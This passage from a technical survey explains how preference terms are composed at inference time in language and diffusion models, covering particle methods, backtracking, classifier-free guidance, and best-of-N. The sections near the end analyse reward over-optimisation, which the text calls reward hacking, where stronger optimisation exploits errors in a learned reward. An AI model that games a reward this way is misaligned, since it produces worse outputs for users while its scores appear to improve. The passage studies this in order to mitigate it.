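With 100 particles in the example above, about 50 start with X and 50 with Y. At the second token, each particle that starts with X gets a weight of 1, and each that starts with Y gets 0.18. The total weight is 50 + 9 = 59, and X has 85% of it, which matches the true product. If the term is a reward and the developer has only an estimate of ψ, the method weights each particle by the ratio of successive estimates and replaces the last estimate with the true reward. Dai and Du note that the results approach the tilted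 distribution as K grows, even when the estimates of ψ are imperfect.

The computation grows in proportion to K. Running a base model, an expert and an anti-expert with 20 particles takes 60 network passes per token position, compared with one for ordinary sampling. Much of this can run in parallel, so the delay may grow less than the computation, but the software has to hold all 20 partial answers in memory.

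A small K can also cause failures that later resampling can't repair. With four particles, there is a 6% chance that all of them start with Y, leaving no X to copy. On long answers, most surviving particles may share the same opening because the software copied them from a few ancestors. The method works best when a poor choice affects the weights soon after the model makes it.

### How small errors in ψ grow with length

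Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when software follows the exact rule using a slightly wrong estimate of ψ. In their three-letter example, suppose the estimate is 10% too high whenever the last letter is an a and correct otherwise. The software then chooses a with probability 52.4% instead of 50%, which hardly matters for one letter. In a string of 1,000 letters, it produces about 524 a's on average instead of 500, while chance alone would usually move the count by only about 16.

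One measure of the damage is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is about 19% for strings of 100 letters, 55% for 1,000 and 98% for 10,000. In general, it grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it nears its maximum.

In the second example, the base model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and the reward favours ones enough that the exact rule would choose them 73% of the time. The estimate of ψ is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it is always one token out of date, so it gives the same value to both candidates for the next token. The preference term therefore has no effect, and the output is the same as the base model's.

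Errors don't accumulate in this way if the estimate is consistent, meaning it is the exact ψ for some other reward. The average of the estimates for the possible next tokens, weighted by their base probabilities, then equals the estimate for the current prefix. The ratio between a tuned model and the model it came from always meets this condition, because the tuned model's probabilities add up to one. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why implicit rewards seem to guide token choices better than separately trained value models. However, the ratio generally doesn't meet the condition when it is used to steer a third model, as in emulated fine-tuning.

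Their remedy, an algorithm called VGB, lets the software delete tokens. From an unfinished text, it either adds a token, with the same relative probabilities as before, or removes the last one. The chance of removal is proportional to the estimate of ψ for the current text, so removal is likely when the possible continuations look poor by comparison. In the delayed example, the software moves back 65% of the time after a zero and 41% after a one, which lets the later information correct the earlier choice.

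VGB can get as close to the tilted distribution as the developer wants if the estimates are always within a fixed factor of the truth and the true reward is available for finished texts. The number of steps grows with the cube of the length, or with its square in an improved version. For a 500-token answer, the square is 250,000 steps before constant factors, while ordinary generation takes 500. If the estimates are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker and the bound on the number of steps grows with the fifth power of the length.

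The experiments are small and use a version of VGB that stops at the first complete text, which can bias the output. In one, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a simple Python function. VGB brought the distribution of test-case lengths closer to the target than following the exact rule without backtracking did, with an error of 70 instead of 92, but made no clear difference to the mix of data types. The theory shows that imperfect estimates need not ruin long answers. It is still unclear whether the correction would take too much compute for a large chatbot.

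### Comparisons with fine-tuned models

Direct comparisons with fine-tuning mostly measure whether a judge or a reward model prefers the answers. They don't measure how closely the answers follow the tilted distribution, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Pang, Xiong and Zhou (2024) made an earlier comparison in *ARM*. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, best-of-N answers beat the human-preferred replies 70% of the time, against 67% for a model trained with DPO and 64% for one trained with PPO. On summarisation and general instructions, best-of-N was slightly behind DPO. Composition gave the best results on all three tasks, including 78% on the dialogues, when Pang and colleagues used it to produce training data. They drew several answers to each prompt, picked among them with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), which approximates the tilted distribution,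 and trained a model with DPO on pairs of these answers.

Shen and colleagues compared token-level methods with DPO on the same kind of dialogue, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 300 prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. In the scores, a tie counts as half a win.

| Method | Score against DPO |
|---|---|
| ARGS (a reward model scores each candidate token) | 26% |
| GenARM | 52% |
| LLMdoctor | 61% |

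With 300 prompts, chance can move a score by five to six points either way, so GenARM was about level with DPO, while LLMdoctor was clearly ahead. In a second test, a 70-billion-parameter model guided by a 7-billion-parameter doctor won 82.5% of comparisons with a fixed reference model, after an adjustment for answer length. The large model trained with DPO won 82.0%, effectively a tie, but using the doctor meant the developer had to train only the small model. Judging by model size, the doctor roughly doubles the computation per token on a 7-billion-parameter model and adds about a tenth on the larger one.

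Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the delay directly in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*. A small tuned model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The software accepts each token with a probability that depends on how likely the token is under the large model relative to the small untuned model. They compared this method with best-of-N, which used 10 answers for Llama-3-8B and 5 for the two OPT models.

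| Large model | Plain: reward, seconds | Best-of-N: reward, seconds | Small draft pair: reward, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.63, 6.5 | 6.37, 58.0 | 6.14, 10.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.21, 5.5 | 3.28, 22.7 | 3.88, 7.8 |
| OPT-13B | 3.13, 9.5 | 3.49, 69.4 | 4.06, 13.6 |

Generation was 1.4 to 1.6 times slower with the draft pair than plain generation, and 4 to 9 times slower with best-of-N. Li and colleagues prove that their method samples the tilted distribution exactly if the small model's tuning is perfect, but they acknowledge that this is hard to verify. They did not test a large model fine-tuned on the same preferences. The answers were at most 128 tokens long, so the results show little about how errors grow with length.

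Berdoz and colleagues applied composition to models already trained with DPO. They used four Llama and Qwen models and six sets of preference data, and scored the answers with a separate reward model. Emulated fine-tuning scored higher than greedy decoding from the DPO model in all 24 combinations, and higher than best-of-2 in 20.

Their own method, alignment-aware decoding, scored highest in all 24. At each step, it discards tokens that are much less likely than the DPO model's most likely token. It then picks the remaining token whose probability DPO training raised by the largest factor. It runs two models for each token, so best-of-2 is the fair comparison for compute. With one of the Llama models on the Nectar data, the DPO model scored 1.45, best-of-2 scored 2.15 and alignment-aware decoding scored 3.63.

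Berdoz and colleagues reject the tilted distribution as the goal. Even with a perfect reward, it can favour a worse answer because the base model gave that answer a higher probability. In the example with three answers, it gives B a probability of 0.38 and C only 0.34, although C has the higher reward. Choosing the answer whose probability increased most during training would return C every time, provided that C was likely enough to pass the filter. This method gains reward but loses the variety that the formula preserves, and it depends much more on the reward being right.

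## Composing terms in diffusion models

A diffusion model works on the whole image from the start, but in the early steps the image is almost pure noise. Applying a preference about the finished image at that stage is as hard as applying a preference about a finished text at the first token. The usual method adds the preference term's score to the base model's score at every step. It is simple and widely used, but in general it does not sample from the distribution its formula describes.

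### Adding scores

Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, so the score of a product is the sum of the scores. For a noisy image xt and a condition c, such as "contains a horse", Bayes' rule gives

∇ log p(xt | c) = ∇ log p(xt) + ∇ log p(c | xt)

Classifier guidance applies this formula directly. The developer trains a classifier to recognise c in noisy images, and at each step the software follows the direction

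s(xt) + w · ∇ log p(c | xt)

where s is the base model's score and w is the strength. The intended result is p0(x) · p(c | x)^w, which is the tilted distribution with log p(c | x) as the reward.

Classifier-free guidance needs no separate classifier. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives ∇ log p(c | xt) = s(xt, c) − s(xt), so the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt replaces the classifier's gradient. One network can make both predictions because its developers leave the prompt out of some training examples. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, note that this comes "at a cost to modularity". The developers must choose the conditions in advance and label the training data with them. With classifier guidance, anyone can attach a new classifier to a finished model, and training a classifier usually takes much less compute than training an image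 generator. For a preference that the base model's developers never considered, only classifier guidance keeps the term fully separate from the model.

Composable diffusion, from *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022), extends the guidance formula to several conditions by adding up their differences:

ε(xt) + w1 · [ε(xt, c1) − ε(xt)] + … + wn · [ε(xt, cn) − ε(xt)]

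A negative weight steers away from a concept, so a user can ask for a horse and a sandy beach but no sunshine. Each step takes n + 1 runs of the network. By composing terms, a model trained on scenes of one to five objects could generate scenes with more than five.

The formula counts the base model once, as the derivation from Bayes' rule requires. *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that averaging the conditional scores does "considerably worse" at satisfying several conditions together, and that dividing by an unwanted distribution requires an exhaustive search for the right strength. *CoInD* (2025) points out that the rules for "and" and "not" assume the trained model has learned that the conditions are independent given the image.

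### Why the sum is inexact

Even with perfect networks, the sum of the scores is usually the score of the wrong distribution. Sampling requires the score of the distribution obtained by multiplying the original distributions and then adding noise, but summing the scores corresponds to adding noise to each distribution first and then multiplying.

To see the difference, suppose one model generates numbers from the normal distribution N(1, 1), with mean 1 and variance 1, and the other from N(−1, 1).

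1. The product of the two clean distributions is N(0, 0.5).
2. Adding noise of variance 1 to this product gives N(0, 1.5). The sampler needs the score of this distribution, which is −x/1.5.
3. Adding the noise to each model first gives N(1, 2) and N(−1, 2), whose product is N(0, 1). The summed score belongs to this distribution and equals −x.

At this noise level, the summed score therefore pulls samples towards the centre 1.5 times as strongly as it should. If the standard sampler uses this score from heavy noise down to none in small steps, the final samples have a variance of about 0.33 instead of 0.5.

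A single condition at strength 1 does not have this problem, because Bayes' rule holds at every noise level. The error appears at other strengths or with several terms. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from a picture with both a horse and a beach or from a picture with neither. Each condition then has a probability of 1/2, and so does the pair, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/4. Conditions that are independent given the clean image are generally not independent given a noisy one. Token-by-token multiplication in language models fails for a related reason, because it combines the terms before the rest of the output determines whether they agree.

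### Repairing it with extra sampling steps

Du and colleagues keep the summed scores but change the sampler. The products of noised distributions form a series that ends, at zero noise, in exactly the right product. It doesn't matter that the earlier ones differ from the noised product, provided the samples match each distribution in the series before moving to the next. The software therefore stops at each noise level and makes several small moves:

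x ← x + (η²/2) · (sum of the scores) + η · (fresh random noise)

This is Langevin sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which repeated random moves gradually bring samples closer to a chosen distribution. In the example, the moves would bring the samples to N(0, 1) at noise level 1 and to N(0, 0.5) at level 0, as intended. A developer can implement a simple version by repeating the ordinary denoising step at the same noise level.

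Langevin moves are exact only when they are infinitely small. A Metropolis test corrects the error by accepting or rejecting each move. The test has to compare the probabilities of the old and new images, but an ordinary diffusion model provides only the score. Du and colleagues therefore trained models that output an energy, and obtained the score as its gradient. They could then also use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives each sample momentum so that it can travel further between tests.

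They tested the samplers on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The model had learned to place one object at a given location, and the composed system had to place up to five. The table shows how often every object was in the right place, according to a classifier.

| Model and sampler | One object | Three objects | Five objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score model, standard sampler | 70.8% | 66.3% | 57.4% |
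| Score model, Langevin | 75.0% | 71.8% | 60.2% |
| Score model, HMC without the test | 79.1% | 73.6% | 62.3% |
| Energy model, standard sampler | 71.0% | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Energy model, HMC with the test | 91.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% |

On the energy model, HMC beats the standard sampler by about 22 points with five objects and by about 21 with one, where nothing is being composed. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from better sampling in general rather than from correcting the mismatch. Even the best sampler does 19 points worse with five objects than with one.

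A test with two-dimensional data isolates the mismatch better because the true product distribution is known. Du and colleagues measured the average log-likelihood of the samples under that distribution (higher is better). The standard sampler scored −6.5. Giving it as many steps as the MCMC samplers raised its score only to −2.9, while Langevin sampling reached 1.8 and HMC 2.4 with the same score model.

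On ImageNet, classifier guidance with the standard sampler produced the requested class 19% of the time. HMC raised this to 90% with a score model and 95% with an energy model. The formula Du and colleagues give for this experiment has a guidance strength of 1. At that strength, perfect networks would leave no mismatch to repair, so the extra HMC moves probably corrected errors in the networks' predictions.

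MCMC can make generation five times slower. An energy model also needs about twice the memory and computation of a score model, because the software has to differentiate the energy to get the score.

### Repairing it with weighted particles

*Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025) follows the summed scores as usual but generates many samples in parallel and gives each a weight. The weights measure how far the usual procedure departs from the intended distributions. The method then resamples by weight, as in sequential Monte Carlo for language models.

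For a product of two models at strength 1, a sample's log-weight changes at a rate proportional to the inner product of the two scores, s1 · s2. The inner product is positive where both models push the sample in the same direction and negative where they push against each other. In the example with two bell curves, it is proportional to x² − 1, so samples outside the range from −1 to 1 gain weight and those inside lose it. This widens the distribution just enough to restore the variance of 0.5.

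For classifier-free guidance, the log-weight grows in proportion to

w · (w − 1) · ‖s(xt, c) − s(xt)‖²

At w = 1 this is zero, which agrees with the earlier result that a single condition at strength 1 needs no correction. The weights add almost no computation because the software has already computed all the scores involved, so the added computation comes from the number of samples.

Skreta and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a widely used open image model, generating 16 images for each of eight prompts that asked for two objects in different colours. ImageReward is a model trained to predict human ratings, and GenEval uses an object detector to check whether the image matches the prompt.

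| Method | Strength | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 7.5 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Corrected, as derived | 5.5 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Corrected, with reduced weights | 5.5 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

With the correction as derived, the weights varied so much that a few samples replaced all the others. A batch of 64 samples ended as nearly identical copies of one image, so each distinct image took 64 times the usual computation. A second version divides the weights by a constant, which makes the correction inexact, and resamples only during part of the process. It produced about 16 distinct images from 1,024 samples, so the computation per image was about the same. The ordinary method had only one attempt per image, and picking the best of 64 ordinary images might have improved its scores too. The comparison also used only eight prompts.

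Skreta and colleagues also used the method to design molecules that should bind to two proteins at once. They multiplied the distributions for the two proteins and estimated binding with docking software. Across 14 pairs of proteins, the mean product of the two docking scores (higher is better) was 64.3 when they averaged the diffusion models' scores, 68.1 with a stronger product of the distributions, and 75.5 when they added the correction. The correction again reduced variety somewhat, lowering the share of valid and unique molecules from 94% to 88%.

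### Rewards that need a finished image

A reward model trained on finished images cannot directly guide a step in which the image is still mostly noise. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, define the missing quantity as the soft value function:

v(xt) = λ · log E[exp(r(x0)/λ) | xt]

E is the average over all the clean images x0 that the base model might produce from the noisy image xt. It is the diffusion counterpart of ψ in language models, where ψ = exp(v/λ). The same exact rule applies, with the next, slightly cleaner image in place of the next token. When the steps are small, adding the gradient of v/λ to the score has nearly the same effect. Classifier guidance is the case where the reward is log p(c | x0) and λ is 1.

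Nobody can compute v exactly for a large model, so practical methods estimate it. The cheapest estimate uses the clean image that the diffusion model predicts from the noisy one:

x̂0 = (xt − σt · ε(xt)) / αt

The software scores x̂0 with the ordinary reward model and computes the gradient of that score with respect to the noisy image. This requires no new training, but the reward must be differentiable, and each step must backpropagate through both the reward model and the diffusion model.

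The predicted clean image is an average of all the images that could result, and the reward of an average can differ greatly from the average reward. Suppose a noisy pixel will become either black or white, with equal probability, and the reward is 1 for either and 0 for grey. Both possible results have a reward of 1, but the predicted pixel is grey, so the estimated reward is 0. The error is largest at high noise, when the overall layout is still forming and the prediction is blurred. A reward model trained on sharp photographs may also behave unpredictably on blurred images.

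A developer can instead train a network to predict v. The base model generates many images, the developer saves the noisy intermediate versions, and the network learns to predict the final reward from them. This method handles blurry early images better than scoring the prediction, but it requires training for each new reward and base model.

Particle methods need only the value of an estimate, not its gradient. Uehara and colleagues consider this important in chemistry and biology, where the reward often comes from a physical simulation that software cannot differentiate. Sequential Monte Carlo works as it does for language models, resampling across a batch of images. When λ is small, copies of one image can fill the batch.

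Another particle method, SVDD, avoids this by drawing several candidates for each image's next step and choosing only among those, so images in a batch never replace one another. Uehara and colleagues recommend it for pushing a reward high, while resampling across the batch can be better at moderate strengths because it removes poor samples. The two kinds of guidance can also be combined, using gradients from a rough, differentiable reward to generate promising steps and the particle method to choose among them with a more accurate reward.

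### A preference classifier for noisy images

*PC-Diffusion* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier S to give every image, noisy or clean, a preference score between 0 and 1. The classifier is trained on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of image pairs in which people chose the image they preferred. The base model is Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), which is older and smaller than SDXL, and its weights stay frozen.

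For each pair, the developers add noise to both images and compare how the classifier's score changes from one noise level to the next. The loss has the same form as in DPO but contains only the classifier's scores, so training needs neither the diffusion model nor a reference copy of it. Training took 2,000 steps with a batch size of 2 on eight GPUs.

During generation, the software takes an ordinary denoising step and adds γ · σt² · ∇ log S(xt), where γ is an adjustable strength. If this lowers the image's preference score, the software adds noise back and tries again, up to five times. Each retry runs the diffusion model again, so the method can use more computation per image, although it saves computation in training.

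Wang and colleagues prove that the guided steps lead from the intended distribution at one noise level to the intended distribution at the next. But the guided steps are valid probabilities only if the score of each noisy image equals the average score of the images that could follow it. The same consistency condition keeps errors from accumulating in language models, and the training loss does not guarantee it. The retries move the output further from the formula, because exact sampling would sometimes take a step that lowers the score.

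The table shows how often PC-Diffusion's image scored higher than the competing image. In each cell, the first number is for the PartiPrompts test set and the second is for prompts from the HPS benchmark. PickScore and HPS predict which image people would choose, Aesthetics scores appearance without using the prompt, and CLIP measures how well the image matches the prompt.

| Compared with | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetics | CLIP |
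|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 62%, 75% | 83%, 83% | 71%, 66% | 59%, 58% |
| SD1.5 fine-tuned with DPO | 57%, 51% | 71%, 69% | 65%, 55% | 43%, 54% |
| SD1.5 fine-tuned with SPO | 50%, 43% | 63%, 55% | 45%, 36% | 61%, 72% |
| SD1.5 fine-tuned with KTO | 57%, 52% | 43%, 41% | 52%, 52% | 45%, 52% |

PC-Diffusion beats DPO on seven of the eight measures. Its results are mixed against SPO, which trains extra reward models during fine-tuning, and KTO, which uses images individually marked as good or bad. A small classifier attached to a frozen model can therefore compete with retraining the whole model, at least on scores from other models.

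### Preference-guided diffusion

In February 2026, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, took the preference term from a fine-tuned model. Their method, preference-guided diffusion (PGD), treats a model trained with DPO as if it were the base model with one extra condition, namely that people like the image. The guided prediction is

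ε(xt) = εbase(xt) + w · [εDPO(xt) − εbase(xt)]

Setting w = 0 gives the base model, and w = 1 gives the DPO model. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond the DPO model. The bracketed term is, up to scaling, the gradient of the implicit reward at the current noise level.

Jiang and colleagues argue for extrapolating because DPO overfits when it trains for long. They illustrate this with a toy dataset of eight clusters of points, four labelled good and four bad. A DPO-trained model drifted away from the ideal distribution and eventually lost some of the good clusters. A lightly trained model stays closer to the base model and makes smaller errors, but it learns a weak preference, which guidance then amplifies at generation time.

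The contrastive version, cPGD, does without DPO. One copy of the base model, the positive module, trains only on images that people preferred, and a second, the negative module, trains only on images that they rejected. Both use the ordinary noise-prediction loss. The guided prediction is

ε(xt) = εbase(xt) + w · [εpositive(xt) − εnegative(xt)]

cPGD applies the expert and anti-expert approach of DExperts to noise predictions instead of token scores. DPO pushes the model away from rejected images during training, while cPGD trains a module on those images and uses it to steer away from them during generation. Training the two modules doesn't require matching pairs. Jiang and colleagues trained each module for 500 steps, compared with 2,000 for the model used in PGD.

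The training data was the second version of Pick-a-Pic, with about 900,000 pairs. The tests used 424 of its prompts and 1,632 from PartiPrompts. For each prompt, six automatic models scored the guided image and the base model's image, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the guided image scored higher. The averages below cover all six models and both sets of prompts. Some are from runs in which Jiang and colleagues replaced the base model with checkpoints that other teams had fine-tuned.

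| Checkpoint used as the base | Unguided | With PGD | With cPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 50.0% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| SDXL fine-tuned with DPO | 65.2% | 74.8% | 71.2% |
| SDXL fine-tuned with MaPO | 60.8% | 73.6% | 71.9% |
| SDXL fine-tuned with SPO | 76.9% | 80.6% | 82.2% |
| SD1.5 | 50.0% | 63.7% | 68.8% |
| SD1.5 fine-tuned with DPO | 63.8% | 66.1% | 71.6% |
| SD1.5 fine-tuned with KTO | 69.9% | 73.4% | 70.6% |
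| SD1.5 fine-tuned with SPO | 61.0% | 66.2% | 71.7% |

The first four rows show win rates against plain SDXL, and the rest show win rates against plain SD1.5. On SDXL, both guided versions score more than five points higher than the published DPO model. On SD1.5, PGD only matches DPO, while cPGD scores five points higher. Some fine-tuned models do better than either guided version of the plain base, most clearly SPO, at 76.9% on SDXL. Jiang and colleagues leave SPO out of the direct comparison because it also trains reward models during fine-tuning.

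Both guided versions raised the average for every fine-tuned checkpoint. A preference term trained once can therefore improve models that its developers did not train, even when those models have already learned from human preferences. All the transfers were between checkpoints of the same architecture, so they don't show that the SDXL term would work on a different one.

Another team trained the published DPO checkpoint with a learning rate about 20 times higher, so part of the advantage on SDXL may come from the training settings. A second experiment gives a closer comparison by training DPO, PGD and cPGD on the same data, a newer set of about a million pairs, HPDv3. The average ImageReward score was 0.66 for plain SDXL, 0.92 for DPO, 1.06 for PGD and 1.14 for cPGD. On HPSv3, a judge from the same project as the data, the scores were 7.1, 8.3, 10.1 and 9.2, in the same order. The guided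 versions also did better than DPO on a smaller selection of high-quality images.

All the evaluations used automatic reward models, some of which are closely related to the training data. PickScore, for example, comes from the project that collected Pick-a-Pic. For cPGD on SDXL, the win rate on the Pick-a-Pic prompts was 80% with PickScore but 51% with the aesthetics model, which ignores the prompt. The tests show that guidance raises predicted human preference, but people might not prefer the guided images by the same margin.

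For SDXL, the scores rose as the guidance weight w increased from 0 to about 6, then fell. Quality dropped less beyond the peak when the terms came from models trained for fewer steps. Very high weights made the images look less natural and eventually chaotic.

PGD doubles generation time because it runs both the base model and the DPO model at every step, and cPGD's formula requires three models. To avoid this extra computation, Jiang and colleagues distilled cPGD into a single model, much as developers distil ordinary guidance. They then generated images with this model and two other fine-tuned models, using the same prompts and random seeds. The distilled model's images scored highest most often under every reward model. In this case, the highest-scoring single model came from composing separate terms and then training the result into the weights.

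## How strongly to weight a single term

A composed system needs a strength for each preference term. A low strength leaves the base model's output nearly unchanged, while a high one can make it worse. In preference-guided diffusion, for example, image scores peaked at a weight of about 6 and then fell. Even a very simple model can reproduce this rise and fall.

### A reward that is accurate only near the base model

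Suppose a base model outputs a number x drawn from the normal distribution N(0, 1). An output's learned reward is x, but its true value to people is x − 0.1x². Adding the reward at strength w multiplies the bell curve by exp(w·x), which moves its mean from 0 to w and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence from the base model is then w²/2, and the expected true value is w − 0.1·(w² + 1).

| Strength w | KL divergence | Expected learned reward | Expected true value |
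|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 32 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | −0.1 |
| 15 | 112.5 | 15 | −7.6 |

The true value peaks at a strength of 5. At 10 it has fallen back to the base model's level, and above 10 it is lower still. The learned reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the system was steadily improving.

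Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem either. About 95% of the base model's outputs lie between −2 and 2, where the learned reward is wrong by at most 0.4. At x = 10 it is wrong by 10, but the base model almost never produces such an output. Learned terms tend to be reliable where there was plenty of training data, and a high strength moves the output to places where there was little. The result is reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. Dai and Du therefore treat the temperature as a limit on how far a system can exploit an inaccurate verifier.

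Developers can also try to repair the term instead of lowering its weight. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, argue that reward models are overconfident because they learn from noisy comparisons and return a single number with no measure of uncertainty. They add a small network, less than 3% of the reward model's size, that estimates which scores are plausible for a given answer. Their method then moves the original score towards the most plausible one. If the original score is outside the range from −2 to 2, the method starts from a random point inside that range instead. This raised the average score on a benchmark for reward models from 42.7% to 46.0%. Three ways of combining several reward models did slightly worse than the single original model. In reinforcement learning, the repaired scores delayed over-optimisation.

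### Best-of-N as a strength setting

Best-of-N has no explicit strength, but N does the same job. Let F(y) be the share of the base model's answers that score below y. If no two answers tie, best-of-N returns y with probability

N · p0(y) · F(y)^(N−1)

because any of the N draws could be y, and the other N − 1 must all score lower. This is a tilted distribution whose reward is log F(y) and whose strength is N − 1. Relative to an answer at the 90th percentile, one at the 99th gains a factor of 1.3 when N is 4 and about 12,500 when N is 100.

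The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model is at most log N − (N−1)/N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) expresses this bound as the average of log(N·v^(N−1)), where v is the percentile of the winning answer. The bound is exact when answers never tie and too high when the base model has only a few possible answers. In the example with answers A, B and C, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.52, while the bound is 0.64.

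The bound grows with the logarithm of N, so doubling the number of draws adds at most 0.7 to it. In the normal example, best-of-100 raises the mean of x to about 2.5 at a KL divergence of 3.6, while tilting by the learned reward raises it to 2.7 at the same divergence. Reaching the peak at 5 would take best-of-N about two million draws. On real tasks, best-of-N overshoots, often within a few thousand draws, which would almost never happen if all reward errors were as smooth as 0.1x².

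### When more samples hurt

Rare but large errors can explain this. Suppose 60% of a base model's answers are right. The reward model scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, except for one kind of wrong answer that it scores 2. The base model produces that kind once in 1,000 draws. Best-of-N then returns a right answer 60% of the time at N = 1, 97% at N = 4 and 99% at N = 10. The rate falls to 90% at N = 100 and 37% at N = 1,000, because 1,000 draws usually include an overrated answer, which gets the highest score.

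Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version of this. They compare best-of-N with some better model and bound its shortfall in true reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

C/N + √(N · ε²)

Here C measures how much more often the better model gives its answers than the base model does, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers. As N grows, the first part shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second part grows because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the second part is 0.1 when N = 100. When N = 10,000, it is 1, which is the whole range of the reward.

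Huang and colleagues show that even with the best N, the worst-case shortfall scales with ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves ε. For ε = 0.01, that is 0.046 compared with 0.01, again ignoring constants. The difficulty is that N controls both the amount of search and the strength of the preference.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, separates them. It aims for the distribution

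p0(y) · max(0, (r(y) − c)/β)

where β sets the strength and c is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's weight rises in a straight line with its reward instead of exponentially, so one overrated answer cannot dominate so easily. The software draws N answers to estimate c, then uses rejection sampling. Drawing more answers makes the result more accurate without making the preference stronger, and the guarantee on true reward no longer weakens as N grows. It is also less work. If the reward range divided by β is 10, rejection sampling from an exponential tilt can need on the order of 22,000 draws, and the linear version on the order of 10.

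Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, with up to 8,192 draws per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, relative to a single ordinary answer.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
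| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The reward model mattered far more than the method. With the weakest reward model, picking the best of 8,192 answers gave worse results than taking the first. The comparison somewhat favours pessimism, because pessimism ran at its best β while best-of-N used a fixed N. Across this and two other benchmarks, many differences between the methods were within the margin of error.

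A reward model can score right answers higher on average and still select wrong ones when N is large. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose the two are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong answers. Then 50% of right answers score above 1, compared with 31% of wrong ones. Above 3, however, wrong answers are about three times as common as right ones, and above 5 they are almost 200 times as common. The paper derives a warning sign of drawing too many samples that requires only the reward scores, but it is designed for cases in which right and wrong answers form separate groups of scores.

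In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust how cautious to be for each prompt. They start from soft best-of-N, which picks one of N answers with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and becomes ordinary best-of-N as λ approaches zero. They argue that this exponential weighting works best when high scores are rare, because it finds the few outstanding answers. When many answers score near the maximum, which they call a heavy tail, they favour the linear weighting of pessimism. Their method estimates how heavy the tail is from the top √N scores, then sets a parameter α between 1 (exponential weights) and 2 (linear weights). An answer with r/λ = 10 gets about 22,000 times the weight of a zero-reward answer at α = 1, 36 times at α = 1.5 and 11 times at α = 2.

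Hsu and colleagues tested this on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three base models, four reward models and up to 1,024 draws. Accuracy under best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. Accuracy under pessimism levelled off early, and the adaptive method reached higher accuracy than pessimism without the later fall. A further test on open-ended instructions showed the same pattern, but it used another learned reward model in place of the true reward. They warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and that their rule for setting α is a heuristic. The rule also relies only on the reward model's scores, which look the same whether the top answers are excellent or overrated.

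Softening the choice has helped less in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-N at four strengths on 60 cases, with ten repetitions each, using a verifier that scored 75 candidate actions for safety and task progress. No single strength gave both the most tasks completed safely and the fewest safety violations under every type of verifier error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

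All these analyses take an imperfect reward model as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study when a system can learn to choose reliably from data alone. In their setting, an answer is either good or bad, and the base model gives a good one with probability at least γ. Drawing (1/γ)·log(1/δ) answers is enough to include a good one with probability 1 − δ, or about 46 draws for γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The system learns from labelled examples to compare two answers, then runs a tournament among the candidates to pick out a good one.

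They prove that this can work exactly when what they call the alignment dimension is finite. The dimension is the largest number of answer pairs for which the possible reward functions allow every pattern of winners. If it is infinite, no amount of data is enough to determine which answers are good. If it is finite, a finite amount of data is enough for any sufficiently large number of candidates, but that amount may depend on the number. So extra samples need not hurt if the developer has enough training data for the number of candidates. The theory also assumes that the system can learn the true reward function, which nobody can guarantee for human preferences.

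### Imitating retraining at another strength

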